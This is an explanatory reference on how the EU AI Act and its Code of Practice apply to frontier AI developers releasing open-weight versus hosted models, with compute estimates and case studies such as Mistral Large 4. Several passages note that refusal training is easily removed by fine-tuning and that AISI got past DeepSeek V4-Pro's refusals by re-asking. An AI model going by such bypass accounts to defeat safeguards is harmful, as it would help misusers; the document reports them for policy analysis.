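# Legal duties of frontier AI developers for open-weight and closed model releases

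## What is an open-weight release, and why does it matter to the law?

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. A few companies build these models, and lawmakers in the European Union, California, New York, China and South Korea have placed duties on those companies. Between them, these laws require developers to test models for severe risks, tell an authority that a model exists, and report serious incidents. The US federal government has its own arrangements, and many developers have also made voluntary commitments.

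A developer's legal duties are fairly easy to picture when it runs the model on its own servers, as OpenAI does with GPT and Anthropic does with Claude. They are harder to picture when the developer publishes the model as a file anyone can download. Some duties still apply unchanged, others become difficult or pointless to perform, and a few disappear because lawmakers chose to treat open models more lightly.

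### Weights and the ways of releasing them

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, plus a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. Training starts from more or less random values and adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts text well, so the weights hold whatever the model has learned. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and train it further. Amazon's Ergo model, published on 1 December 2026, has 1.1 trillion weights, and according to TrustList's *Ergo launch* the most compact version takes up 626 gigabytes. That fits on an ordinary external hard drive, though running the model takes specialised hardware.

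A developer can keep a finished model for its own staff. More often it offers hosted access. Users type into an app, or their software sends requests through an API (a programming interface), and the developer's machines send back answers. The developer can limit hosted access to chosen customers. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted cyber defenders (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Google gave partners access to Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and opened it to the public two weeks later. Neither company gave customers any weights. Once anyone outside the company can use the model, this reference calls internal use and hosted access together a closed release.

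A developer that gives the weights to selected partners, such as a cloud company or a research group, relies on contracts and the partners' security to keep control of them. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online for everyone.

An open-weight release lets people download the weights without approval, usually from Hugging Face, the main public repository for models. People often call this "open source", which overstates how much is released. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves that term for releases that also include the training data and code, so that others can study or rebuild the model, and gives the OLMo models from the research institute Ai2 as an example. Such releases are rare near the frontier. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable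 open releases and finds that none includes the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. The EU AI Act has its own test for open source, in which the licence is important.

### What the developer can still do afterwards

| Form of release | Watch use | Block users | Patch | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hosted access | Yes | Yes | Yes, for everyone at once | Yes |
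| Weights to selected partners | Only if the partner shares its records | By contract | If the partner installs the new version | By contract, unless a copy has leaked |
| Downloadable weights | No | No | Only for users who choose to switch | No |
| Full open source | No | No | Only for users who choose to switch | No |

Hosted access gives the developer control because every request passes through machines it runs. The developer can log requests and scan them for misuse. If it finds someone building malware, it can close the account and adjust the model so that the same method fails for others. If the model turns out to be more harmful than expected, the developer can switch it off.

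None of this applies to a copy on somebody else's computer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes the same losses as permanent in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). Removing the file from Hugging Face stops new downloads from that page but doesn't affect existing copies. A developer that finds a flaw can publish a corrected version, and careful users will switch to it, but a person who wants the flaw will keep the old file.

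After an open-weight release, the only safeguards that remain are those the developer built into the weights beforehand. The usual method is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. It works to a degree. Mistral, the French developer, reports that its Large 4 model, as published, refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests on average across three public tests. But AISI notes that people with access to the weights can often undo refusal training easily. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, refused some of AISI's test tasks, AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

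Users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it, that is, training it further on their own data. Lawyers call such a user a downstream modifier, and it is an open question how far the original developer should be responsible for what a modifier does.

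Another approach is to make the model less able to do harm. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, cut training data on hacking before it published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. A user then has to teach the model the missing skill, which is usually more work than removing a refusal.

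A developer can forbid military use in its licence, but to enforce the ban it must find the user and take them to court, possibly in another country. Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that Chinese military users adopted Meta's open-weight models despite such a ban.

A developer can release the same model in more than one form, which complicates the legal position. Millward (2026) reported in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* that Amazon sells hosted access to Ergo through its Bedrock service and also lets customers download the weights. If Amazon bans an abusive customer from Bedrock, that customer can still download the same model from Hugging Face.

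Other developers release their models in stages. Moonshot opened hosted access to K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. Mistral offered Large 4 as a preview on 6 October and planned about three weeks of testing with developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities before publishing the weights, according to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. During those weeks, a developer that learns something alarming can still withhold the weights.

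For many customers, the developer's loss of control over released weights is the selling point. A hospital or a bank can run downloaded weights without sending data to anyone, and no supplier can alter or retire the model it uses. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that Mistral pitches Large 4 to businesses worried about losing access to closed AI. A legal duty to keep a model recallable would take away the assurance that they can keep using it.

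### Three kinds of duty

The duties compared in this reference fall into three kinds, and losing control of the weights affects each of them differently.

In a safety assessment, a developer works out whether a model could contribute to severe harm and decides what to do about it. Several laws also require a safety framework, which is the developer's written policy for doing this. Most of the work happens before release, so a developer can do it for either kind of release, but the content should differ. The developer can count on filters and account bans to catch some misuse of a hosted model, but should assume that users will remove the safeguards from an open-weight one. It also has only one chance to get the decision to release the weights right.

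Registration or notification means telling an authority that a model exists or that it has crossed a legal threshold. The developer fills out a form with facts it already has about the model. Publishing the weights doesn't interfere with this, so where open models don't have this duty, it's because of how lawmakers drafted the law.

Reporting covers what happens later, mainly through incident reports, in which a developer notifies an authority that a model has caused, or nearly caused, serious harm. A developer can only report incidents it knows about. If it hosts the model, it may find evidence in its own logs. If the harm involves downloaded weights, it depends on victims, journalists, police or researchers to notice the harm and trace it to the right model, which someone else may by then have renamed and trained further.

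### Training compute, and why laws count it

A law about frontier models has to define which models it covers. Most legislators have used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations performed to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or one multiplication. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models, if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, or ten million billion billion operations.

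The usual estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

where a token is a word or a piece of one. The 6 comes from counting. When the model processes a token, each weight in use takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Training then runs backwards through the model to work out how each weight should change, at roughly twice that cost, so another four.

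The formula counts only active parameters because most large models now use only part of their weights to process each token. Franzen reports that Mistral Large 4 has a trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. Using the full trillion would overstate the compute about twentyfold. With 49 billion, each training token takes about 3 × 10^11 FLOP, and the model reaches the EU's threshold after about 34 trillion tokens.

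The hardware gives a second estimate of the training compute. Franzen reports that Mistral used 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips for roughly two months, or about 2 × 10^10 chip-seconds. If each chip sustained between 0.5 and 1 × 10^15 operations a second, a reasonable guess for this type of hardware, the total is between 1 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is at or somewhat above the threshold. The estimate is rough, and a developer this close to a threshold could argue that its model falls below it.

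Laws set thresholds by training compute, even though the worry is about what a model can do, mostly because compute is known early and is hard to dispute. A developer knows its approximate compute from its budget before training begins, while nobody knows the model's abilities until people have tested it, and they can disagree about the tests. A high threshold also spares small developers, who could not afford to cross it. Among models of the same period, more compute has also generally meant more capability.

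The match is loose and gets looser over time, because better training methods extract more ability from the same number of operations. A fixed threshold therefore slowly comes to include less remarkable models while missing some efficient and capable ones. The formula also suits only the main phase of training, in which a model learns from a fixed body of text. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as the earlier Kimi K3 with substantially more computing spent on post-training, the later phase in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces what succeeds. A calculation based only on K3's original training text would leave out that additional computing.

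A compute threshold also doesn't depend on how the developer releases the model. It determines whether a law applies, but the form of release affects how much of the law the developer can carry out.

### Who publishes weights now, and how far behind they are

This matters largely because open-weight models are months, rather than years, behind the frontier. The strongest at the start of December 2026 is the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights have been on Hugging Face since early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). The strongest American one is Ergo, and the main European one is Mistral Large 4, released in late October. Most of the other capable open-weight models are also Chinese, including Z.ai's GLM series and DeepSeek's V4 models.

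*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap in general ability between open-weight and closed models. Raschka took each open-weight model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a scale for comparing models over time, and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first scored as high. As of 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier, and Ergo was 177 days behind. These lags grow by a day every day until someone publishes better weights. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. The lags also leave out models that companies keep for internal use, so the distance to the best model in existence is probably larger. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used a different index and found an average lag of four months for the period from January 2026.

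Researchers measure hacking ability separately because it is what governments currently worry about most. In its July study, AISI estimated that open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months in this area, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The lower end comes from 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, on which Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. The upper end comes from simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step. On one of these, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert around 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has fewer such networks, and they contain no active defenders.

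In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed models on cybersecurity (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The estimate uses an index that combines several cybersecurity tests. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests. The comparison also predates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.

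So estimates of the gap between open and closed models run from about two months to seven, depending on the model, the skill and the date of measurement. The low figures may understate the gap. An earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see or train for.

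The results Amazon (2026) published with Ergo show the same pattern. On DeepSWE, a public coding test, Ergo scored 74.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 77.9, both ahead of Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 at 71.3. On software tasks from Amazon's own businesses, which Amazon had kept out of training, Opus 5.5 led with 85.3, while Ergo scored 65.4 and Kimi 58.6.

Even the longer estimates are short compared with the time it takes to pass legislation. AISI treats the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. It also cautions that past results don't predict whether open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, the leading closed model on Raschka's index, was released in November. If the lag stays at three to seven months, weights on a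 par with it will be free to download in the first half of 2027.

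## What does the EU AI Act require of every frontier model, and what does open-source status remove?

If a developer in 2027 publishes the weights of a model as capable as Claude Fable 5.2, it will probably have the same duties under the EU AI Act as Anthropic has for Fable. The Act exempts open-source developers from some paperwork, but not for models in its most capable category, which includes nearly all frontier models.

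The rules are in Chapter V of the Act, which covers general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into their products. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the chapter through its AI Office and explains how it interprets the rules in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Under the guidelines, a model is normally general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. That compute threshold is a hundredth of the one for systemic risk.

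Under the Act, a company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market is the model's provider. A developer places a model on the market by opening an API to EU customers or by uploading the weights to a public repository for download in the EU, even for free. When it uploads the weights, the developer is the provider, not the repository. Being a Chinese company or giving Kimi away therefore doesn't exempt Moonshot AI from Chapter V. If a developer clearly excludes the EU from the places where others may use its model, and another company still builds the model into a product for the EU market, the Commission treats that other company as the provider.

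Chapter V has applied since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as hiring tools, but in Chapter V it replaced only one paragraph, Article 56(6), on the codes of practice that developers can follow to show compliance. The change removed the Commission's power to give such a code general validity across the EU. The Omnibus did not change Articles 51 to 55, which include the open-source exemption.

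### Which models pose systemic risk

A model belongs in the systemic-risk category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model has them once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

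The European Commission counts compute more broadly than the usual formula does. Developers must also include the compute used for fine-tuning, other post-training, and generating private synthetic data, including samples they later discard. The extra post-training that turned Kimi K3 into K3.1 Pro would count. The Commission treats later work by the same developer as part of the same model, so a new version number doesn't reset the total.

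The Commission does not count computing for safety tests or failed experiments toward the threshold, nor the training of a "teacher" model in distillation, where a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. Excluding the teacher leaves a fairly large gap, because a developer could use 10^26 FLOP to train one, keep it private, and publish a capable student whose own training stayed under the threshold. The legal presumption would not apply to the student, so the Commission would have to designate it instead.

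The Act's criteria for designation are in an annex, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces as *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*. They include the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, and the model's test results, autonomy and access to tools. The last criteria concern reach. The annex presumes a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model, and it also lists the number of registered end-users. These counts suit hosted models, but they could badly understate how widely companies use an open-weight model, because nobody has to register with the developer to run a downloaded copy.

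### Notification and the right to object

*Article 52* requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. This deadline can fall before training starts, because the Commission expects developers to estimate total training compute before the main training run and to submit a notification if the estimate exceeds the threshold. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains the method. A 30% margin of error is acceptable.

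The duty to notify the Commission applies however the developer plans to release the model. A developer that intends to publish the weights may have to notify the Commission months before anyone can download them. If it fails to do so, the Commission can still designate the model as a systemic-risk model and fine the developer. The Commission must also publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, while protecting trade secrets.

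With its notification, a developer can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite passing the threshold. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission has ruled out the argument that a developer's safeguards keep the model safe, because it considers safeguards a way of managing systemic risk, not evidence that the risk is absent. This seems right for open-weight models, because users can easily undo refusal training.

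Open-weight developers have a better argument in the definition of high-impact capabilities. It refers to the most advanced models of the time, so the bar rises as the frontier advances, as the Commission accepts. The Commission also considers how far a model exceeds the threshold and how well it scores on benchmarks. Mistral, for example, could point out that Large 4 is barely over the threshold, if at all, and that several closed models are ahead of it. The argument might still fail, since the gap is only a few months and the Commission could reasonably count a model that close to the frontier among the most advanced.

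Winning this argument would free both open-source and closed developers from the extra duties for systemic risk, and open-source developers would also regain the open-source exemption. Even then, the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later.

### What providers have to do

The European Commission's *Article 53* lists four duties that apply to general-purpose models whether or not they pose systemic risk:

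- The provider keeps technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, including evaluation results, and gives it to the authorities on request.
- It gives companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and can't do and to meet their own legal duties.
- It adopts a policy for complying with EU copyright law. In particular, it must identify and respect opt-outs by copyright holders who don't want their work used for text and data mining.
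- It publishes a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used for training, following a template from the AI Office.

Providers must also cooperate with the Commission and national authorities.

Article 54 also requires providers outside the EU, such as Amazon and Moonshot, to appoint an authorised representative in the EU by written mandate before placing a model on the EU market, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. This gives the AI Office a contact inside the EU for compliance questions. Under *Article 54*, a representative that has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules must end the mandate and immediately tell the AI Office why.

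Article 55 applies only to models with systemic risk and adds four duties, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* summarises. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level. It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures. It must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack and theft. Article 55 contains no exception for open-source models, although some of these duties are harder to carry out once the weights are public.

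### What open-source status removes

Article 53(2) exempts open-source models from the first two duties in Article 53, which are to provide documentation for authorities and for companies building on the model. Article 54(6) removes the duty to appoint a representative. Neither exemption applies to a model with systemic risk.

| Duty | No systemic risk: closed, or open-weight but not open source under the Act | No systemic risk: open source under the Act | Systemic risk, however released |
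|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation for authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative, for providers outside the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Notifying the Commission | No | No | Yes |
| Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

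The European Commission justifies the exemption by saying that open-source models help research and the European economy, and are already transparent because anyone can inspect them. But the weights reveal little about the training data or how the developer handled copyright, so the Act still requires a copyright policy and a summary of the training data.

The transparency argument works well for the second set of documentation. To qualify as open source, a developer must already publish information on the model's capabilities, limitations and technical requirements, which is much of what a company building on the model needs. The argument works less well for the first set, because weights don't show how the developer trained and tested the model or how much energy it used. An open-source developer below the systemic-risk threshold doesn't have to keep a file on these things ready for the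 authorities. The Commission can still request the information, but that is slower than asking for a document that already exists.

This exemption is separate from the one in Article 2(12), which concerns AI systems. A system is a finished product, such as a chatbot or a CV-screening tool, and a model is a component of it. Article 2(12) takes free and open-source systems out of the Act unless they are high-risk, fall under the Act's list of banned practices or have transparency duties under Article 50. It doesn't release the developer of a model from Chapter V, because Article 53(2) would then have nothing left to exempt.

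The Digital Omnibus left Article 2(12) unchanged but added to the banned practices. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited certain AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban can apply to open-source systems too. Lawmakers accepted in the regulation's recitals that the corrective measures a provider can reasonably take depend on how it released the system, and gave open-source release as an example.

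### What counts as open source

To qualify for the exemption, the developer must release the model under a free and open-source licence, not charge for it, and publish the weights together with information on the model's architecture and use. The developer doesn't have to publish the training data or code, so the Act is less strict in that respect than the Open Source Initiative's definition.

The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. If one of these rights is missing, the European Commission doesn't consider the licence open source. It gives four examples of terms that disqualify a licence:

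- a limit to research or non-commercial use
- a ban on redistributing the model or parts of it
- a requirement to get a further licence once a product has more than a certain number of users
- a requirement to get a separate commercial licence for particular uses

A developer can keep the exemption while requiring users to credit it or to share modified versions on the same terms. It can verify users' identities for security, provided it doesn't unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. It can also forbid uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, such as bioweapons work, if the restriction is proportionate and based on objective criteria. Here too the Commission is more lenient than the Open Source Initiative, whose definition of open source rules out any restriction on fields of use.

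Under the bar on charging for the model, the Commission also counts it as monetisation if users must buy support to get access, or if businesses must pay while academics get the model free. Collecting personal data in exchange for access counts too, unless the developer uses the data strictly for security and makes no money from it. Optional paid services are allowed, so a developer can sell hosted access to a model, as Amazon does with Ergo through Bedrock, as long as people can also get the weights for free.

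The order of release matters, though. The Commission treats a model as monetised if it is available only on the provider's own paid platform. If a developer opens paid API access in October and publishes the weights in November, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro, the model is on the market in October but doesn't yet meet the conditions for open source, because nobody outside the company can download it. On this reading, if the model is below the systemic-risk threshold, the developer would need both sets of documentation for those few weeks, and a representative too if it is based outside the EU. The Commission doesn't discuss staged releases and may not care much about such a short period, but a cautious developer would still prepare the documents.

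### Two licences against the test

Apache 2.0, a common permissive licence for software and models, lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the work free of charge, including in commercial products. People who pass the work on must include the licence, keep the copyright notices and say which files they changed. The licence does not limit the number of users or forbid particular uses. A model under Apache 2.0 easily meets the exemption's licence condition, and it should qualify for the exemption if the developer also publishes an adequate description of the architecture and intended uses.

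Meta's licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, doesn't meet the Act's conditions for open-source status. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta can refuse. Only a handful of companies are that large, but the Commission's list of disqualifying terms covers user thresholds of any size. Meta's use policy also withholds the rights to Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people living in the EU and companies with their main office there. That exclusion is hard to reconcile with the requirement to give access to anyone interested. The policy's bans on dangerous uses, such as weapons development, might well be acceptable on their own.

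The result makes a practical difference for Llama 4 Scout, one of the smaller models in the family. Meta reports that it has 17 billion active parameters and that training used about 40 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × (17 × 10^9) × (40 × 10^12) ≈ 4 × 10^24 FLOP

for the main training run. That is under half the systemic-risk threshold. With an Apache licence, Meta would need only a copyright policy and a training summary for Scout, besides cooperating with the authorities. With its own licence, it must also prepare both sets of documentation. Since Scout was on the market before August 2025, Meta has until August 2027 to do so.

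For a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the choice between these licences does not change the developer's duties under Chapter V, unless the Commission accepts that the model poses no systemic risk.

### Models that stay inside the company

A developer may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, or may never release it. Two of the Act's definitions appear to put such a model outside Chapter V while it is unreleased. The Act defines placing on the market as making a model available for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

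The European Commission nevertheless treats a model as placed on the market if the company uses it in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. Screening job applicants in Paris with an unreleased model would probably qualify. It is less clear whether using one to write the code for a public chatbot would. That use seems essential if the company could no longer maintain the chatbot without the model, but the Commission gives no example of this kind.

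The European Commission's position may be stricter still for frontier models. Its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, says that purely internal use is exempt only if it isn't essential to a product or service, doesn't affect people's rights, and doesn't involve a model with systemic risk. Taken literally, the last condition means that developers can never use this exemption for models with systemic risk.

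The legal basis for this is recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act. Courts use recitals to interpret an EU law, but a recital can't create a duty that the articles don't contain. So a company that runs a model only on its own servers in California, for its own research, has a good argument that it hasn't supplied anything to the EU market.

The argument is much weaker for a company that plans to release the model in the EU later. It has to notify the Commission as soon as it knows the model will cross the threshold. It must also assess systemic risks, including those from the model's development, as the wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* shows. The Commission expects the provider to assess risks throughout the model's life cycle, which it considers to begin with the main training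 run.

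## How do the EU's safety duties work once weights are public?

Article 55 of the EU AI Act sets out the safety duties for systemic-risk models in a few lines. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025 as a voluntary way to comply, gives the practical detail. Its chapters on transparency and copyright concern every general-purpose model. The Commission considers the third chapter, on safety and security, relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

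Independent experts led the drafting of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Its safety chapter is meant as a guide for demonstrating compliance, but following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. A developer that refuses to sign the code has the same legal duties and must show in some other way that it meets them.

The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, which had signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the list, although DeepSeek and Alibaba were already publishing some of the strongest open weights. The initial signatories therefore included the developers of Ergo and Large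 4 but not the companies behind most of the capable open-weight models.

### Mistral Large 4 as a test case

Mistral Large 4 was first a closed model and then an open-weight one. Mistral opened hosted access on 6 October 2026 and published the weights on 29 October, after three weeks of extra training that raised the model's coding and cyber defence scores, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*.

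Mistral announced the model without a figure for its training compute. The hardware suggests 1 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP for the two months before the preview, and the extra training counts towards the total. Mistral gives the number of chips as 3,800. If it had used all of them for those three weeks, at the speeds assumed earlier, they would have added

3,800 × (1.8 × 10^6 seconds) × (0.5 to 1 × 10^15 FLOP per second) ≈ 3 to 7 × 10^24 FLOP

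That would put even the low estimate above the systemic-risk threshold. The actual addition was probably smaller, because the data centres were also serving preview users.

So Large 4 is probably over the threshold, but its official status isn't public. Mistral may have notified the Commission, and may have argued that the model poses no systemic risk. Mistral classifies its previous model, Large 3, only as a "General Purpose AI Model". The experts who chaired the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have the systemic-risk duties. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of the text, they urged the Commission to consider raising the threshold and to make it easier to contest. Either change might take a model like Large 4 out of the category.

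Mistral published the weights with a model card, a compressed version for newer Nvidia chips, and test scores. Cornelißen (2026) noted the next day, in *Mistral Large 4*, that a detailed technical report was still to come. Mistral has been much less open about its training data. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* quotes the company's policy of not communicating about its training datasets. That policy is hard to reconcile with the public summary of training content that the Act requires.

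The licence is a modified version of the permissive MIT licence. Cornelißen describes it as free until the user sells hosting of the model. That limit on use probably disqualifies Large 4 from the open-source exemption. If so, Mistral gets no exemption for publishing the weights, whether the model is above or below the threshold.

Suppose that Large 4 does pose systemic risk. The Code's steps then apply as follows.

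| Step | While the model is hosted | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Ready two weeks before release | Unchanged |
| Risk assessment | Can count on filters and account bans | Altered: should assume users remove safeguards |
| Model report | Due by the day of release | Unchanged |
| Safeguards | In the model and on the servers | Altered: only those in the model |
| Protecting the weights | Required, with one exception | Empty |
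| Monitoring | The developer's records and outside sources | Altered: mostly outside sources |
| Incident reports | Due 2 to 15 days after the developer learns of its model's role | Same deadlines, but the developer may never learn |

### Assessing the model before release

A safety framework under the Code sets measurable capability levels for each major risk and describes the safeguards required at each level. The developer must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. Hosted access is enough to put a model on the market, so Mistral needed an approved framework by 22 September, whether or not it planned to release the weights. The developer must also review the framework at least once a year, taking into account how it expects to release models over the following 12 months.

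The risk assessment always covers four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be, and decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Tests should be tougher for an open-weight release. The Code requires testers to match the skills of the people likely to misuse the model. Those people can retrain an open model, so testers should retrain it too and measure what it can do when it no longer refuses. The developer must also leave a safety margin in case users get around the safeguards or the model's abilities improve after the assessment. That margin should be wider for an open model because the developer can't tighten access later.

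Mistral did something close to this during the preview. Cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities tested a version with reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities, according to Mistral. But the preview lasted 17 working days before Mistral released the weights, and the Code gives 20 working days as an example of enough time for most evaluations. Mistral may have started some tests earlier.

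The model also changed while people were testing it. Mistral reports that its score on Terminal-Bench, which tests how well a model works in a computer's command line, rose from 28% in the preview to 41% in the published version. Under the Code, a developer that materially improves a model through further training must complete a new full assessment before putting the improved version on the market. Assessing only the preview wouldn't have been enough for the version Mistral published.

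### Safeguards that have to survive retraining

The chapter, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires signatories to use safeguards that are sufficiently robust against jailbreaking (prompting a model in ways that bypass its refusals) and hostile fine-tuning, "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy". A developer of open models might read this as requiring only what is feasible for an open model. It could also mean that an open model needs stronger safeguards, because users can attack the safeguards more easily.

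The stricter interpretation fits the rest of the chapter better. Signatories agree to interpret every measure with the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk, and they may release a model only if the remaining risk is acceptable. Nothing in the chapter lets them accept a higher risk because they prefer to publish the weights.

The developer of a closed model can concede that the model would be dangerous without safeguards and show that the safeguards work, but an open-weight developer has to show that the risk would be acceptable even after users remove them. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data helps with this, and the Code lists it as a possible safeguard.

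This is awkward for Mistral because it advertises the model's skill in cybersecurity. One test asks a model to reproduce a real vulnerability and then patch it. Mistral reports that the preview scored 82%, the highest of any model, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused the task. Defenders need to reproduce flaws to fix them, but attackers can use the same skill to exploit them. The published version refuses malicious requests at a high rate, but this offers less protection once a user can retrain it.

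Mistral's better argument is that comparable abilities were already public. Mistral reports scores of 51% for Large 4 and 57% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, another open-weight model, on the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, which measures how well models find and fix flaws. The Code lets developers consider other models on the market when they analyse a risk, but it doesn't make such a comparison a general defence, and the AI Office hasn't made public how much weight it would give one. If the Office accepted the argument freely, each developer could point to the previous release, and the hacking ability of public models could rise in small steps without any developer having to justify the total increase.

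The Code also counts a staged release as a safeguard, including "not making the model parameters publicly available for download initially". Mistral's three-week preview fits that description, but the protection ended when the weights became public.

### The report to the AI Office

The developer writes a model report and must give the AI Office access to it by the day the model goes on the market. The report includes test results, sample outputs, the developer's reasons for considering the risks acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. These requirements are the same for open-weight and closed models.

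Most of the report can stay confidential. The AI Office normally receives it without redactions, but the developer publishes a summary only if this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. Mistral could therefore have filed a long report on Large 4 that outsiders have never seen.

A signatory also has to update the report every six months for its most capable models, unless the model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting haven't changed. An open-weight developer would have a weak case for using this exception just because its published file never changes. The Code's examples of relevant changes include new tools and more computing power when the model runs, and users can add both to downloaded weights. It is less clear whether further training by a downstream modifier requires the developer to update its report.

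### What other public weights change

The Code exempts signatories from protecting a model's weights from theft if the model is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. A thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. So when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, signatories no longer had to protect the weights of any weaker model.

Large 4 may have qualified for the exception during its preview, since Cornelißen places it behind the best Chinese open models. But the Code doesn't define how to compare models with different strengths. A model that is weaker overall might still be better at virology, so its developer should be cautious about claiming the exception.

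Signatories can also do less if their model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. They can then skip outside evaluation and the public summary for the risks in question. The conditions are much stricter here:

- The reference model must have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or have passed a full assessment whose report the AI Office has received.
- The new model must score no higher on relevant tests, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
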